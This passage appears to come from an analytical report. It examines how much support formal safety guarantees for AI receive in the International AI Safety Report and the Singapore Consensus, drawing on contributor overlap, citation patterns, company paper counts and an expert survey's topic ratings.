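Critics and supporters of formal guarantees can agree that nobody has one for a chatbot today and still disagree about whether guarantees deserve research and whether they deserve priority over other safety work. Dickson accepts that guarantees are unavailable and welcomes verified code for power plants, but doubts that proofs can make general AI safe. Tegmark would ban artificial general intelligence that comes without quantitative bounds.

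In one sentence of the 2025 Consensus, Tegmark and colleagues write that strong assurance about frontier systems is not possible with current methods, but that continued work "may help". An expert who gives formal methods a 5% chance of success and one who gives them 80% could both accept that wording. This probably helped the sentence stay in through several rounds of comments, but it also means the sentence shows little about how hopeful the contributors were.

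### What contributors agreed to

The Report's disclaimer that it does not represent any individual's views reflects real disagreement. In the 2025 edition, the contributors jointly state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", including how to reduce risks. They don't list the questions, so a reader cannot tell whether guarantees are among them.

Tegmark and colleagues wanted the 2025 Consensus to bring together points of broad consensus, but they also "attempted to be inclusive of both terminology and research topic suggestions". These aims conflict, because a list that includes people's suggestions can contain topics with only a few supporters. Their account of the process mentions comments and revisions but no vote, so a topic could get in because one participant proposed it and nobody objected. Few would have had a reason to object, since an extra entry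 in an unranked list takes nothing away from anyone else's topic.

A topic's inclusion is fairly weak evidence that experts in general think it deserves research, and no evidence that they would fund it ahead of other topics. It does show that contributors either didn't push to exclude the topic as worthless or failed to get it excluded.

Casper and Mindermann make a stronger claim for the 2026 edition, calling it a "scientific consensus" and reporting "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities", although the executive summary gives no figure for how many contributors agreed. Even if they are right, this is little evidence that experts agree on prioritising formal methods. The executive summary omits formal methods, and the note for policymakers, which is meant to cover the directions "experts judge most urgent", doesn't mention the section on quantitative verification.

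### The authors of the main source

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has seventeen authors, five of whom appear in the contributor lists of the full editions of the Report and the two editions of the Consensus.

| Document | Authors of the paper who took part |
|---|---|
| 2025 Report | Bengio (chair); Russell and Dalrymple (senior advisers) |
| 2025 Consensus | Bengio, Russell and Tegmark (planning committee); Dalrymple (contributor) |
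| 2026 Report | Bengio (chair); Russell (senior adviser) |
| 2026 Consensus | Bengio, Russell and Tegmark (steering committee); Tan Zhi Xuan (contributor) |

Russell and Dalrymple had also advised on the Interim Report. Tan Zhi Xuan, who was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024, appears in the 2026 list under the National University of Singapore.

Four out of more than 100 contributors is a small share, but three of the four had senior roles. These three were among the eight people who prepared the first draft of the 2025 Consensus and the fourteen on the 2026 steering committee. None of the 17 belonged to the Report's writing group in either full edition, and only one of them, Bengio, had authority over the text, as chair.

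Bengio is also connected to the passage on guardrails. The 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues lists LawZero among his affiliations, and LawZero is building the Scientist AI that both editions of the Consensus recommend studying. Sam Ramadori, also from LawZero, joined the contributors for the 2026 edition.

The same people wrote much of the cited evidence. Five of the Interim Report's eight passages on proof cite a source, and in four of them the source is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 2025 Consensus cites three works for its passages on guarantees: the same paper, the study by Michaud and colleagues that extracted programs from small networks, and the Scientist AI paper. In these passages, the two documents cite only four works. Bengio or Tegmark co-wrote all but *GoEX*, the paper on software for running a model's proposed actions.

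It isn't necessarily improper for a committee to cite its own members' work, because leading researchers will often have written the main papers on a subject. But most mentions of guarantees in the two documents lead back to one position paper, and a policymaker who sees them in several places might suppose that several research groups had reached the same view separately.

The two documents are also not independent of each other. Four of the eight planners of the 2025 Consensus had worked on the 2025 Report, Bengio as chair and Russell, Dawn Song and Zhang Ya-Qin as senior advisers. Sören Mindermann, the Report's scientific lead, and Stephen Casper, one of its writers, then coordinated the writing of the Consensus. When the two documents agree, the second therefore adds much less evidence than a document from a separate group would.

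### How the advocates' presence affects the evidence

People who favour formal guarantees helped decide what went into the documents. Their involvement makes the documents less credible as evidence that formal guarantees deserved inclusion, but more credible on the point that such guarantees don't yet exist, because these people accepted that statement.

A rough calculation shows that "not yet" is stronger evidence when it comes from an advocate than from a sceptic. Suppose an advocate would write it with a probability of 95% if guarantees were unavailable, but only 10% if somebody had produced one, since the advocate would want to announce it. The statement is then 9.5 times as likely if guarantees are unavailable, so a reader who began with even odds should now be about 90% confident that they are. A sceptic who followed the field less closely might write "not yet" 99% of the time if it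 were true and 60% of the time if it were false. A reader who began with even odds and heard it only from the sceptic should be about 62% confident.

If guarantees deserve research, an advocate might say so 99% of the time, and if they don't, the advocate might still say so 90% of the time. That ratio of 1.1 would raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 52%. These percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact values. An advocate's statement is much stronger evidence when it concedes a weakness in the advocate's own field than when it recommends funding that field.

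The concession is smaller than it looks, however, because saying "not yet" doesn't weaken a group's case for research funding, which depends on the problem being unsolved. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself calls the approach "promising and underexplored". Bengio, Russell and Tegmark are also co-authors who share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate opinions would be. Dickson's agreement is stronger evidence, because he criticises the approach and reached the same conclusion about today's systems by a different route.

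The paper argues that its approach is necessary for AI safety and that the main alternatives are inadequate. If the approach's advocates had been able to write their own views into the 2025 Consensus, that argument would probably appear there. Instead, the document recommends research on red-teaming, interpretability, model editing and the monitoring of untrusted systems, and gives guaranteed safety by design only a short subsection. Whether the other contributors held the advocates back or the advocates didn't press the point, the text offers no support for giving guarantees priority.

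### The agendas behind the 2025 Consensus

Tegmark and colleagues list 13 research agendas and reviews as inputs alongside the 2025 Report. The 13 include documents from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as well as several academic surveys. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is not among them.

Tegmark and colleagues don't cite any of the 13 in the passages on guarantees either, although they do cite them for other topics. They cite Anthropic's recommended research directions when discussing how models develop personas, and an academic review led by Usman Anwar when discussing the difficulty of filtering training data. The passages on guarantees most likely came from the committee or from participants, not from the company and government agendas. This is only indirect evidence, because an agenda can discuss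 formal verification without being cited for it.

The topic had appeared before the committee took it up, though. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed a set of agendas, including at least two of the 13, and consulted experts to divide safety research into 11 categories, one of which was "safety by design". They attributed the lack of guarantees to how little researchers understand about trained networks, as the 2025 Report did, and some reviewers of their study called guaranteed safe AI a particularly ambitious topic.

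### What AI companies publish

Delaney and colleagues then counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They searched the companies' websites, and collected preprints whose first author worked at one of the three and whose title contained certain safety terms. They kept papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that were relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to the category that fitted it best. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, 19 were about interpretability and two were about safety by design.

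Even a count of two may overstate the companies' work on guarantees, because the category also includes papers on defining concepts such as agency mathematically and on building AI by copying the structure of the human brain. These papers would count even if they proved nothing about a system's safety.

The number could also be too low. Companies don't publish everything, and the search missed relevant papers whose first author worked elsewhere or whose title used different words. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge this problem for research on interactions between AI systems, where they counted no papers although DeepMind had a team working on related questions. An error in their code also excluded some papers until they corrected it in September 2024.

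The low count may reflect commercial incentives rather than a belief among the companies' scientists that the research is worthless. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have little commercial reason to do it. Long-term research attracts less public attention, regulators can't easily require basic research, and a system with a proof of safety may at first be less capable than its rivals. They concluded that safety by design might progress slowly without outside funding. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, has provided some, putting £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI.

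The 2025 Consensus cites this study as evidence that researchers neglect model organisms, the deliberately flawed systems that help to test safety methods. The Consensus doesn't mention that Delaney and colleagues put safety by design in the same small group of neglected topics. This omission suggests that the committee wasn't intent on promoting guarantees.

### A survey that asked for ratings

Experts were not asked to compare topics for either the publication count or the Consensus. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) criticised several overviews of the field, including the 2025 Report and the 2025 Consensus, for not trying to rank research directions, though they described the overviews as high-quality. Without a ranking, they argued, funders may follow the best-known laboratories and currently popular approaches, and overlook less visible work that would do more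 good. The 2026 Consensus partly meets this criticism by calling itself a "prioritised research agenda" and picking out urgent topics, but it doesn't give scores or record who disagreed.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate topics in their own areas of expertise between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each topic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. A topic's "promise" was its average importance score multiplied by its average tractability score, with a maximum of 25. Of the 105 topics,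 76 received enough ratings to rank.

| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |
| Defending against attacks on chatbots | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |

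The two topics on guarantees have importance scores close to 4, which means "agree". These scores are better evidence that guarantees deserve research than anything in the Consensus, because the people scoring the topics had to give an opinion and could give a low one. The topics' ranks of 45th and 54th are evidence against giving guarantees priority, at least for a grant of this size. But defences against attacks on chatbots ranked 51st, and few people would call that problem unimportant, so a middling rank shouldn't count heavily against a topic.

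Averages also hide how much people disagreed. Verifiable architectures had the highest variance of all the topics ranked. O'Brien and colleagues don't publish individual scores, but the figures they do publish are enough to work some of them out. Twelve people rated the topic's tractability, with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 2.97. The scores must therefore add up to 40, and since

variance = (sum of squares − 40²/12) / 11,

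their squares must add up to 166. Only one set of twelve whole numbers from 1 to 5 fits: five people strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress, one agreed, two were neutral, one disagreed and three strongly disagreed.

The same method leaves two possible sets of responses on importance. Either eight people strongly agreed, three disagreed and one strongly disagreed, or seven strongly agreed, two agreed, one disagreed and two strongly disagreed. In both cases nobody was neutral, most of the group thought the research very important, and a quarter to a third disagreed that it was important. The average of 3.92 hides this split by suggesting mild support, and a document that reported only their common ground would not have shown it either.

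The ranking is fragile because it is based on so few people's scores. If the three lowest tractability scores were missing and nothing else changed, verifiable architectures would rise from 45th to 19th. Only three or four people scored the topic in first place. Different people also rated different topics, and some may have been more generous than others.

The sample isn't fully independent of the documents either. O'Brien and colleagues chose example papers for each topic and invited each example paper's first author to respond. For verifiable architectures, the examples were *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues on error bounds for guardrails, so Dalrymple and Bengio were presumably invited. The responses were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether either of them replied. If they did, they probably raised the topic's score, and it might have ranked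 below 45th without them.

The survey and the publication count both come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, but they measure different things and produce very different orders:

| Area | Company papers counted by Delaney and colleagues | Ranks of related topics in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and oversight | 31 | 32nd to 69th |
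| Interpretability | 19 | 13th to 60th |
| Safety by design | 2 | 45th and 54th |
| Model organisms | 1 | 22nd |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | 15th |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 7th to 18th |

The areas with the fewest company papers mostly ranked high in the survey. This makes sense, because the survey asked what extra money would achieve, and extra money usually achieves more where little work has been done. Safety by design is the exception, since it had few papers but ranked only in the middle. Many of the specialists who rated it doubted that a modest grant would help, so neglect by companies can't fully explain why guarantees get so little attention.

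The size of the grant may explain part of that doubt. Another $10 million might not change much when the UK had already committed £59 million. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that their question puts long-term research at a disadvantage. An expert could give formal verification a low score for tractability and still support a ten-year programme.

Only 12 of the 53 respondents rated verifiable architectures, and 11 rated formal verification. Respondents chose which areas to rate and had limited time, so others may have known the subject too. But if a similar share of the 100 or so contributors to the 2025 Consensus felt able to judge its passages on guarantees, that would be about 23 people, and the others' agreement would mainly reflect trust in their colleagues.

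The survey also closed before the 2026 advances in AI-written formal proofs. Respondents who gave a low score because proofs take too much labour might give a higher one now, but those who thought nobody could write the specification would have less reason to change their minds.
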